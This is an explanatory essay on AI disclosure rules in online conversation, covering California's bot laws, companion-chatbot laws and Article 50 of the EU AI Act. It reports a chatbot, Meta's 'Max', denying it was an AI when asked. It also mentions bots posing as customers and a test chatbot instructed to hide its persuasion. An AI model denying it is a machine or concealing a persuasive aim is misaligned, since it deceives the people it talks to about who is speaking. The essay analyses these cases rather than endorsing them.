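# Do mandatory AI disclosure rules work in online conversation?

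## What disclosure rules require and how to judge them

AI disclosure rules require someone to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, or reading text that an AI system wrote. Some are laws, such as California's law on bots that sell things or seek votes, and the transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies and volunteer moderators write others for their own sites. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) counts 18 social media platforms with principles on disclosing or labelling AI content. Most bills on the subject have failed. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 legislative documents from the three years to January 2025, most of them American, and only seven had become law.

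The rules differ considerably in what they require and who must comply. The same text can fall under several rules or none, depending on how it reached the reader.

### One reply, three senders

Suppose the owner of a house built in the 1930s asks on a home-repair forum whether a heat pump would keep it warm. A reply written entirely by a language model says that it would, with larger radiators, and recommends a particular heat pump.

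In one version of the story, an autonomous bot posts the reply, meaning an account or program that sends messages without a person approving each one. European law covers this case. Article 50(1), published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires the provider (the body that develops an AI system or puts it on the market) to design any system that deals directly with people so that they learn it is AI. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks among the systems in scope. California's law is narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity only when the person using it means to deceive them about the content in order to promote a sale or sway a vote. A manufacturer's bot that poses as a satisfied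 customer could break this law, but a hobbyist's bot that answers heating questions for fun could not.

Suppose the owner instead asks the question in the chat window on a heating company's website, and the company's chatbot sends the same words. Article 50(1) applies again, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission reads that exception narrowly. It covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot open to the public. If an employee properly reviews the model's draft and sends it, the duty to notify no longer applies, because the customer is then talking to a person. The duty still applies if a human merely could step in.

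In the remaining version, a forum member pastes the question into a chatbot, copies the answer and posts it under their own name. This makes them a human relay, someone who posts or sends text written by a model as if it were their own. The law mostly does not cover this case. The European Commission excludes from Article 50(1) any output that reaches the reader through "another person disseminating the content". Article 50(4) covers some published text, but it binds only deployers, meaning those who use AI professionally, and only for text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It also exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Neither provision covers a member who helps a stranger in their spare time. Article 50(4) may cover an installer who pastes in answers every day to win customers, if the answers make claims about safety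 or sustainability and nobody checks their substance. California's law concerns a bot's artificial identity, which a human's account does not have.

The chatbot's provider must still include a machine-readable mark in the text or its metadata so that software can detect that an AI produced the text. This applies even when the customer uses the system privately. But the homeowner cannot see the mark, so in practice only the forum's own rules can require the member to tell anyone.

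### Four kinds of rule

An identity notice is a statement that the other party in a conversation is an AI. A content label is a visible mark on a particular post, comment or message saying that an AI produced it. An identity notice in a chat window isn't attached to the text of the answer, so people who later read that answer somewhere else don't see the notice.

Labels can also have different purposes. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn of harm. Co-author David Rand pointed out to MIT Sloan that much AI content misleads nobody and that much misleading content involves no AI. If the advice about radiators is sound, an "AI-generated" label on it is accurate, but a warning of harm would be wrong.

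An intent disclosure also states what the people behind an AI system have told it to achieve and for whom. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested one in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Before a chat about a policy issue, some participants saw a card quoting the chatbot's actual instructions: the position to argue for, the method of persuasion to use, and the order to conceal that it was persuading. On the heating company's website, the equivalent would be a line telling the customer that the assistant has instructions to sell a particular pump. The European Commission expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for someone, to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, but it does not expect them to disclose their goal.

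An outright ban, such as the one on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, forbids AI text whether or not the poster discloses it. Bans and disclosure rules create very different incentives. Under California's bot law, a person who discloses the bot is not liable, but on a forum with a ban, the same disclosure admits a violation. A labelling rule at least gives people who relay AI text a permitted way to post it.

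### Who can be bound

A disclosure rule can place the duty on the model's developer, the operator who deploys the model, the platform that carries the text, or the person who posts it. Fábrega and colleagues found that 26 of the 43 documents they studied required users of AI tools to disclose, 14 required model providers to add disclosures to their output, and seven prohibited removing those disclosures (some documents did more than one). Lawmakers have therefore most often placed the duty on users, who are the hardest to monitor.

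Developers are few and easy to find, but they lose control of a text once someone copies it. Operators know what their system is for, so an intent disclosure has to come from them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr concede that an operator can misreport its purpose, so they want these disclosures to be auditable. It can also be hard to determine who the operator is. For example, the European Commission does not consider a company a deployer if it commissions an advertisement from an agency and takes no part in deciding whether the agency uses AI.

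Platforms can see how an account behaves across thousands of posts, and they can attach labels themselves. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, LinkedIn, Pinterest, X and the pornography site XHamster don't require users to disclose AI content but say they detect and label it themselves. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to do this when they only host what others made. Under Article 50, the European Commission can only encourage them to preserve marks and labels, which it does "strongly". That leaves disclosure to the person posting, who always knows where the text came from and is usually other people's only source for that information.

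### Four tests

Four tests show whether a disclosure rule works: whether people obey it, whether readers notice the disclosure, whether the disclosure changes what they believe or do, and whether anyone can detect and punish a breach. A rule can do well on one test and badly on another.

Compliance is hard to measure. Anyone can count the posts that carry a label, but calculating a compliance rate also requires counting the AI posts that don't. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) describes how AI use in American elections comes to light. A campaign may label its own material. If it doesn't, its spending reports or a platform's label may reveal the AI use, and if those don't, researchers have to detect the AI content themselves. Forum members file no spending reports, so researchers studying the human relay have to rely on detection or on surveys that ask people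 what they have done.

Whether people notice a label is easier to test. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with 1,500 British adults, one group saw only an AI label, on a card before the chat and a banner during it. Afterwards, 97.8% of that group recalled the label, but 29.5% of the people who had seen no label also remembered one. Some people in the labelled group may therefore have guessed that there was a label because they had obviously been talking to a machine.

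People may notice a disclosure without it changing what they think or do. Failing to find a difference is not enough to show this, because the study may have been too small to detect one. A claim that a notice "does nothing" should rest on an equivalence test, a statistical test that can show an effect is smaller than a stated size.

Breaches are easiest to detect in the heating company's chat window, because an inspector can open it and look for the notice. A bot account is harder to check, but it leaves a pattern of activity that the platform can examine. A person who relays AI text may leave no evidence except the wording of the post, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* finds that enforcing platforms' disclosure rules largely depends on being able to tell AI content from other content. A detected breach may also carry no stated penalty. Fábrega and colleagues found no mention of one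 in 22 of their 43 documents.

Disclosure rules outside AI face these difficulties too. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider surveyed compulsory disclosures in lending, medicine and contracts and concluded that they generally fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics that produces such laws, the incentives of those who must disclose, and people's limited ability to use the information. People who relay AI text seem to have especially little incentive to disclose it, since readers tend to value AI text less and to think less of those who use it.

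### What a rule is for

In reaching their verdict, Ben-Shahar and Schneider assume that disclosure is meant to improve decisions, but it has other aims too. The European Commission combines several when it lists impersonation, fraud, manipulation at scale, informed choice, societal trust and human dignity as the concerns behind Article 50. Four aims should be distinguished: preventing deception, protecting people from influence, keeping a forum human, and respecting a right to know.

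The deception at issue is a false belief about who is speaking or who wrote the words. A clear identity notice corrects the false belief about who is speaking as soon as someone reads it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the AI label left the chatbot about as persuasive as before, while adding the intent disclosure cut the chatbot's persuasive effect roughly in half. The label's failure to protect people from influence does not count against it as a remedy for deception.

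Labels cannot achieve another aim, which is to keep a forum human. If bots wrote every reply on the home-repair forum and labelled each one, they would comply fully with a labelling rule, but people would no longer be talking to each other there. Only a ban that people obey serves this aim in full. Fisher (2024), in *Something AI Should Tell You*, gives two reasons to care about this aim, though Fisher uses them to argue for labels. The first is that respect for free expression is partly respect for people who choose what to say, and a bot promoting an opinion has no such claim to be heard. The second is that conversation depends on an expectation of sincerity, which Fisher worries could weaken if "fleets of undercover bullshitters" join in.

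*Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024) gives the clearest defence of the right to know. Marchegiani defines autonomy as the ability to act according to one's values and argues that some false beliefs damage it. For example, a traveller who boards the Cambridge train believing it goes to Oxford has made a choice that doesn't serve their intention. Marchegiani also borrows a test from the law of informed consent, which holds that patients should be told whatever a reasonable person in their position would consider when deciding. Someone who stays patient and polite with a helpdesk chatbot because they believe it is a human with feelings lacks a fact of this kind.

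That test doesn't require disclosure to change the decision. A patient who hears the risks and has the operation anyway still had a right to hear them, so a measured effect of zero does not refute the right to know. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a response to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, makes the same argument about compulsory disclosure in general. It says that if the duty rests on respect for autonomy, it holds whatever the disclosure costs and whatever people then decide, so a rule that changes no decisions has not failed. One can accept the rest of this argument while doubting that the duty holds whatever the cost.

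Under this argument, a rule need not change belief or behaviour, but it must still pass the other three tests. People have to receive the notice and be able to see it, and the European Commission rightly rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions. The notice must also tell people something they don't already know. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, knew they had been talking to an AI, so by Marchegiani's reasoning the label gave almost none of them information they lacked. The homeowner reading a reply under a human name is much less likely to know that an AI wrote it.

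Whether the right extends to that homeowner is disputed. Fisher holds that when someone adopts a chatbot's text as their own and pastes it into a post, it becomes part of their expression, so there is no argument for a label and no feasible way to enforce one. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, reply in effect that posting a text under one's name signals authorship as well as endorsement. They regard the resulting deception as trivial for tidied-up meeting notes but serious for a eulogy that the dead woman's friend did not write themselves, unless the friend has a strong excuse such as overwhelming grief.

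On a forum that exists for advice, Sahebi and Montefiore have the stronger argument. Fisher himself supports labels partly on the grounds that language models make different mistakes from people, so readers need to check their text differently. Those mistakes are still there when a person copies and pastes the text. If the member has never seen a heat pump and has checked nothing, the homeowner will take the reply for experience and weigh it accordingly. Fisher's point about enforcement is much harder to answer, but the homeowner would still have a claim to be told even if nobody could catch the member.

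## Chatbot disclosure laws in California and New York

California passed the first American law on bot disclosure in September 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Senate Bill 1001 (SB 1001) took effect on 1 July 2019 and is still the state's general rule on bots. Its supporters were worried about the 2016 presidential election and about fake popularity online. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (Schwartz, 2019) cites a legislative analysis which found that Russian agents had published more than 131,000 messages on Twitter. *No Bots About It* (Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks, 2018) describes Devumi, a marketing company that sold followers and likes from at least 3.5 million automated accounts, some 55,000 of which used the names, pictures and other details of real people. In both cases a few people controlled many accounts that looked like a crowd, and the law fits that problem much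 better than it fits one forum member posting an answer written by a chatbot.

### What SB 1001 forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". The statute doesn't explain "substantially all". Schwartz thought that a customer service account might fall outside the definition if an employee takes over after a few automated questions. The word "account" is also ambiguous, since a Twitter bot plainly has one but the chat window on a heating company's website may not. When legislators tried to rewrite the definition in 2025, they changed "account" to "account or application".

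To break the law, the person using the bot must intend to deceive people about both its artificial identity and the content of its messages. The pump manufacturer's bot that poses as a satisfied customer meets both conditions, because it hides that it is a bot and falsely claims to have bought the pump. A bot could instead use a human-sounding name, make no claim to personal experience, give accurate advice and recommend the manufacturer's pump. The manufacturer would still be hiding that it was a bot, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the manufacturer meant to deceive anyone about the content.

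Limiting the law to sales and votes excludes many more bots. Schwartz gives the example of @chp_la, an automated account that passed on California Highway Patrol alerts. Its operator could have disguised it as a person without breaking the law. The law also doesn't cover a bot that spreads medical rumours if it sells nothing and doesn't try to influence an election. Anscombe and colleagues argue that customer service doesn't "incentivize a purchase", so even a shop's helpdesk bot may not be covered.

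They still suggest that retailers disclose their bots. Courts often hesitate to dismiss allegations of deceptive intent early in a case, so a company with a good defence could face a long lawsuit, whereas disclosure removes liability. The disclosure has to be clear and conspicuous, and Schwartz expected the word "bot" in an account's name or biography to be enough. SB 1001 may have had most of its effect on cautious companies, which can protect themselves with one line of text. That protection is of no use to people running a covert influence campaign, because disclosure would defeat their purpose.

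The law imposes no duty on social media companies or other service providers of online platforms. An earlier draft, which EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group) criticised in 2018, would have required platforms to take and investigate reports of suspected bots. The final text defines online platforms as sites or apps with at least 10 million monthly American visitors. That figure limits only the exemption, and the law's prohibition covers any public-facing website or app. Schwartz applies the figure to the whole law and concludes that bots on retail websites escape it, but the statute doesn't support this reading. The exemption is still a serious weakness, since platforms are best placed to notice when hundreds of accounts behave like a single account.

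### Who enforces SB 1001

California's disclosure law specifies neither a penalty nor an enforcer. *I Am Robot* (2019), by the law firm Perkins Coie, points to the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general seek court orders and up to $2,500 per violation. That law covers business practices, so it is poorly suited to political bots.

Private individuals probably can't sue under SB 1001 itself. California's courts look for signs that the legislature meant to allow such suits, and Schwartz found none. The only hint about enforcement was an estimate that it would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, less than the cost of one full-time lawyer. A deceived customer could sue for fraud instead, but would also have to show that they justifiably relied on the lie. Schwartz therefore wondered whether SB 1001 would amount to more than an extra "obligation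 not to defraud". The law could add most in elections, where a misled voter would find it hard to prove reliance or a loss, but nobody has an obvious way to enforce it in those cases.

In *People v. Robots*, Stricke (2020) reports that most criticism of the law concerned this missing mechanism and sets out how a lawsuit might work. One obstacle is that someone suing an anonymous bot operator has to ask a court to order the platform to reveal the operator's identity, and the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits such orders. Stricke expected suits over commercial bots to have the best chance of success.

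Five web searches and one news search found no enforcement action under SB 1001 in the seven years since it took effect. They did not cover court dockets, so a case without press coverage could exist. The lack of known cases more likely means that few people have looked for breaches than that everyone obeys, because the law names no enforcer and there is often no identifiable defendant. The attorney general's office does take on AI companies over other matters. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit that November accusing OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

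### AB 410 and the human relay

In February 2025, California Assemblymember Lori Wilson introduced a much broader bill, AB 410, which dropped the intent requirements, the limit to sales and votes, and the exemption for platforms. Under the amended version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed in its first message that it was a bot, answered truthfully if asked whether it was one, and never tried to mislead people on the point. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could take for a human. The attorney general and local prosecutors could have sought court orders and $1,000 per violation.

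The duty to answer truthfully matters because a chatbot can contradict its own label. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) quotes tests by the magazine WIRED on Max, a chef character that Meta had built into its messaging apps. Max was labeled as AI under its picture, but when WIRED asked whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" and added, "No AI here". The label would probably have protected Meta under SB 1001 despite these answers. An inspector could easily test the duty to answer truthfully by asking the chatbot whether it is an AI. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) observes that while a company can easily add an opening notice, it needs to test a model against many hostile prompts to be confident that the model won't deny being a machine.

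That committee also made the amendment that matters most for human relays. The original bill placed the duties on the bot, and Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, objected that the bill's definition seemed to treat bots as persons. The committee moved the duties to the person using the bot and added the word "autonomously", which in its view exempted bots "with some form of human oversight". It compared this exemption to a 2024 California law on medical messages, under which a clinic can leave out the AI disclaimer if a licensed provider has read the message.

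A forum member who pastes in a chatbot's answer falls outside the amended AB 410 for two reasons. The bill defined a bot as an automated account or application whose output comes substantially from generative AI. The member's account isn't automated, even if a model wrote every post on it, because the member posts the text by hand. Even if a court read "automated" broadly enough to include the account, the member wouldn't be using it to communicate autonomously, which the bill also required.

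The amendment could also have exempted people who are much closer to running bots, such as someone with 50 accounts who uses a program to draft every reply and approves each one with a click. The medical law requires the provider to read or review the message, but AB 410 did not define "autonomously", so it left open whether a glance would be enough. The European Commission's demand for a proper review is stricter. Without any exemption, AB 410 might have covered people who use software to translate or tidy up their own messages. But the exemption also gave operators a cheap way around the law, because they could hire someone to approve the messages.

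LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the bill passed the Assembly 77 to 2 on 3 June 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee 13 to 0 on 15 July. Microsoft supported it, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition. On 29 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill back, which kept it from a vote of the full Senate. In *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Appropriations had warned that the new penalty might lead to more lawsuits, with a day in court costing about $10,500 in staff time. Cost may have been the reason the committee held the bill back, but its analysis predates the decision and doesn't explain it. A year later, GovBuddy's *AB 410* still listed the bill as waiting in the Senate.

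### The free-speech objection

SB 1001 is narrow partly because EFF fought the first version, which would have required all bots to identify themselves. In a May 2018 letter, EFF (2018) sympathised with concern about Russian bots and spam but asked the bill's author to withdraw it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and a compulsory label is compelled speech. EFF argued that bots often carry "the speech of real people, processed through a computer program", and that the bill would have covered parodies and art projects. It drew on a paper by Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo to argue that concern about political or consumer manipulation could not justify making artists reveal whether a person was behind a work.

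EFF also argued that requiring every bot to carry a label would threaten anonymity. People would start to demand proof that unlabelled accounts belong to humans, and many people have good reasons not to identify themselves. Oakland Privacy later raised the same concern about AB 410, with whistleblowers in mind. SB 1001 makes the person using the bot responsible for disclosure, and placing the duty on the provider instead can ease this problem. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that the first version of the AI Act bound providers, so a regulator could enforce it without unmasking the person using the bot.

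The California legislature added the limits that now make SB 1001 hard to apply in response to EFF. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* praises the amended law as narrowly tailored and as a possible template for other laws. The intent requirements and the restriction to sales and votes protect the law from a constitutional challenge, but they exempt most undisclosed bots.

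When AB 410 reopened the argument, EFF wrote that requiring disclosure from all chatbots, rather than just malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. The Assembly privacy committee called both points "debatable" and gave three replies.

The committee first argued that only humans have free-speech rights, so the question is how much of a human's message remains in a bot's output. The committee had raised First Amendment concerns about SB 1001 in 2018, when a typical chatbot repeated lines that a programmer had written. A language model, by contrast, produces sentences that nobody wrote or foresaw. The committee cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in the 2024 Supreme Court case *Moody v. NetChoice*, that technology may weaken the connection between an output and a person's right to speak. But Barrett was writing only for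 herself, in a case about how social media companies moderate posts.

The committee also argued that disclosure is a mild burden, because a bot could still say anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot, and courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements. It saw an important public interest in letting people know whether they are talking to a human when they might reasonably be mistaken.

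These replies are convincing for a chatbot that its operator leaves to improvise, but weaker for a campaign bot whose operator has written detailed instructions about what to argue. The committee conceded this, quoting the legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues, who think carefully crafted AI output may well convey a person's own ideas. Yet people have the most reason to want disclosure from these tightly instructed bots. EFF's objection would apply in full if a state tried to make human relays label their posts, since someone who posts words under their own name is speaking in the ordinary sense, whoever drafted them.

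### Companion chatbots

New York and California have since regulated companion chatbots, which people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners. These laws apply to the companies that operate the chatbots. Those companies are easy to find, and nobody has to prove what they intended.

New York's law, Article 47 of the General Business Law, came first. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) says it took effect in November 2025 and lists safety protocols among the operator's duties. As enacted, the law also requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. This requirement covers both adults and children, and the state's attorney general enforces it.

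California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. With some exemptions, it covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies with general-purpose chatbots may struggle to tell whether they are covered.

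PPC Land's *California law requires AI to tell you it's AI* explains that SB 243 requires an operator to disclose that its chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. An adult who downloads an app to design an AI girlfriend already knows it is an AI, so the operator may not have to notify them. But if the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must issue reminders every three hours, according to compliance advice from the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

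SB 243 also gives users a right to sue, which Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes as a first for an AI chatbot law. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a user who wins can get their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order. Those sums could add up quickly across many users and many missed reminders. But only users injured by a violation can sue, and someone who never saw a notice but knew all along that the companion was artificial would have trouble showing an injury. The right to sue may therefore do more to enforce the law's other duties, such as maintaining a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide.

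Other states are following. Orrick lists laws in Oregon and Washington that are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's includes disclosure duties and damages of $1,000 per violation, and Washington's requires notices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures that year.

Congress could override all of these laws. In November 2025 it was considering a provision in the annual defence bill that would have overridden state laws on AI risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced a letter against the provision from 36 state attorneys general of both parties, who stressed the risks to children. Congress left the provision out of the final act. It has also not set a national rule on bots, and the Bot Disclosure and Accountability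 Act did not pass in the Congress of 2019 to 2021.

### Whether repeated reminders help

A notice at the start of a conversation can correct a user's mistaken belief that the companion is human. A reminder three hours later serves a different purpose, because by then the user has usually known for a long time that the companion is artificial. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 410, described that bill's notice as a way to "interrupt the immersion of user interactions". That reasoning fits New York's reminders better than it fits a single opening notice.

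Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human could hurt some of the people these laws are meant to protect. Someone with few friends may turn to a companion chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. They already know it isn't human, and being told again may make them feel more alone. If the reminder appears while they are describing thoughts of suicide, they might stop talking before the chatbot refers them to a crisis service. The risk is greatest for heavy users, who would see the most reminders.

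There are reasonable answers to this. People who know they are talking to a chatbot can still lose sight of that during a long and emotional conversation, especially if the chatbot, like Max, insists that it is real. Children may find this harder to keep in mind than adults do, which supports California's decision to require regular reminders only for minors. Operators could also write gentler reminders that suggest taking a break or calling a friend. And a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking for hours may be making them lonelier, so an interruption could be useful even if unwelcome.

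Tests of whether warning banners weaken a chatbot's influence can't show which effect is larger, because a reminder might leave a user's opinions unchanged and still affect their mood. A better trial would assign regular users of companion chatbots to receive reminders or not, then track their loneliness, distress and contact with other people over several months. Until someone runs such a trial, California's narrower rule is easier to defend than New York's, because it exposes fewer isolated adults to a possible harm for an uncertain benefit.

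California has already gone beyond requiring reminders. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of child-safety laws that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 1119, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An operator that chooses not to check ages may therefore apply those protections to lonely adults too.

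### AB 1609 and the right to reach a person

On 28 September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1609, which requires disclosure of customer service chatbots and gives customers some recourse. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. They may not present a customer service chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would likely think it was human. Unlike SB 1001, the new law doesn't require proof of intent to deceive, and it clearly covers complaints and technical support as well as sales. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before.

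During business hours, a customer can also ask for a human agent. The company must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. After that it must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. A company satisfies the good-faith requirement if it follows commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, but this defence covers only access to an agent, not a missing notice. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers cannot sue.

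The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the notice requirement originally applied to anyone operating a customer service chatbot for Californians, and that large online businesses would have had to provide a human within five minutes. The final law does not cover smaller companies, hospitals or credit reporting agencies. The heating company from the earlier example would almost certainly be too small to be covered. A company with revenue below the threshold could therefore still avoid disclosing its chatbot if it expects disclosure to reduce sales, unless SB 1001 or general consumer law applies.

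For the companies it does cover, AB 1609 is more useful than a notice alone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a company executive's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. A business that sells customer service software or advice may not be a neutral pollster, but if the figure is roughly right, many customers would ask for a person if they could, and AB 1609 lets them. Compliance is also easy to check, because an inspector can open the chat, look for the notice, ask for a human and time the wait. But the inspector can't see where the agent's words come from. The law defines an agent as a natural person but doesn't stop that person from pasting in a model's reply.

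## Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of any size, whether or not they mean to mislead anyone, and to companies abroad that sell their systems in the EU. By contrast, California's SB 1001 covers only bots whose operators mean to deceive, and AB 1609 covers only large companies. Article 50 places no duty on people who use AI in their private lives.

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2026 explaining how it interprets Article 50. Authorities will rely on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

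### Three duties that affect conversation

Article 50(1) requires providers to notify users that they are interacting with an AI system by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission's guidelines accept a line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" near the box where the user types. They reject a name like "assistant", a general statement that the website uses AI, and a bare mention of the underlying technology. One prominent notice is usually enough. Providers will probably have to repeat it if the users include children or elderly people, if the chatbot gives advice on health, money or law, or if users may become attached to it. The guidelines don't specify how often to repeat the notice, unlike New York's AI companion law.

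The provider must also make sure the system discloses what it is when someone asks, as California's AB 410 would have required. The guidelines go further and require disclosure when the conversation suggests that a user is confused, even if the user never asks.

No notice is necessary if it is obvious that the system is an AI. To rely on this exception, a provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system and judge how well informed and attentive an average member of that audience is. The European Commission wants "almost no doubt left" in that person's mind. Characters in a single-player video game can pass this test, but a chatbot open to the general public rarely will, because its users include children and people with cognitive disabilities. An app for designing an AI girlfriend, which may need no notice for adults in California, would probably need one in the EU.

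The EU's stricter approach protects the people easiest to fool, but it shows many users notices about something they already know. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without a label. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere.

Article 50(2) requires providers to put a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark or metadata, in their systems' output and to make a detection tool available to anyone who may come across that output. The duty covers summaries and rewrites that change a text's style or meaning, but not source code, single words, translations or corrections of grammar and spelling. If a chatbot writes a forum member's post, the text should therefore carry a mark, but not if it only fixes the commas in a post the member wrote. This is a sensible line, though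 readers have to look for the mark. Article 50 requires that people receive the information by their first exposure to the content, and the European Commission takes this to mean the moment someone decides to check.

Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, so a small private chat group falls outside the rule. Public interest is a broad category that includes politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

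All three duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. By then, the EU had amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed most of the rules for high-risk AI until December 2027. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the Omnibus's only change to Article 50 was to give providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. The notices and visible labels were due in August for both old and new systems.

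### A shop's chatbot

If the heating company buys its chatbot from a software firm, the software firm is the provider and has to design the notice. The heating company is only a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. But if the heating company has a chatbot built for it, or retrains an existing one, and runs it under its own name, it becomes a provider itself.

A shop that uses a chatbot might hide the AI notice because it expects customers to buy less from a machine. The European Commission holds the provider, here the software firm, responsible for keeping people informed throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, so the firm ought to build a notice that its clients can't easily switch off. A customer with a complaint against the shop itself might have to rely on EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a product or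 service.

The chat needs no visible label under Article 50(4) because the company hasn't published it. If the customer returns to complain about a broken pump, one notice may no longer be enough, because the European Commission lists complaints handling among the situations where people are more likely to be misled.

### An agent on a forum

The European Commission expects providers to build AI agents that disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to meet a person, including on sites the provider may never have heard of. Suppose someone tells an agent to find customers for heat pumps, and it starts answering questions on a home-repair forum. The disclosure has to reach each new person the agent interacts with, so telling only the person who asked the question isn't enough. In practice, the disclosure would have to appear in each post or on the account.

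The European Commission says the agent should also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This would help the homeowner, who would learn that a pump seller is behind the advice. It also raises EFF's concern about anonymity again, because a dissident who uses an agent to post about a government would have to let the agent name them. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, so a court might not follow the Commission on this point.

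The developer of a free software component has no duty under Article 50, but someone who assembles components into a working bot may count as its provider. The exclusion for personal use removes only the duties of deployers, so a hobbyist who writes a forum bot for fun may have to disclose it, while one who pastes in the same answers by hand does not.

### A campaign's reply bot

Two duties apply when a political campaign runs a bot to answer voters' comments on a social network. The bot's provider must ensure that it identifies itself as a bot, and the campaign must label the replies as AI-generated because it is a deployer publishing text about politics. A reply that only thanks a voter for their support needs no label, because it conveys no facts or opinions. In private messages, the bot only has to identify itself.

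The campaign can avoid both duties by having staff properly review each reply and send it themselves. Voters are then no longer dealing directly with an AI, and the replies don't need a label as long as someone takes editorial responsibility. The campaign could therefore publish thousands of replies without disclosing that a model wrote them.

The European Commission has tried to make this exception time-consuming to use. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including at least the facts. Correcting the grammar or glancing at the text before clicking "approve" isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. If a model rewrites the text after the review, the exception no longer applies. The campaign should also publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. At two minutes per reply, one employee could check 240 replies in an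 eight-hour day, far fewer than a bot could write.

An inspector can't tell from the replies alone whether anyone checked them. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* advises organisations to document their editorial workflows, and an authority would probably have to ask for those records. A log showing that one person approved 3,000 replies in an afternoon would be good evidence of a breach.

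The exception makes more sense for a newspaper than for a campaign. A newspaper's editor takes responsibility for an article and can correct it, and readers mostly want to know whether it is true. A voter exchanging comments with a campaign may also care whether someone from the campaign is listening.

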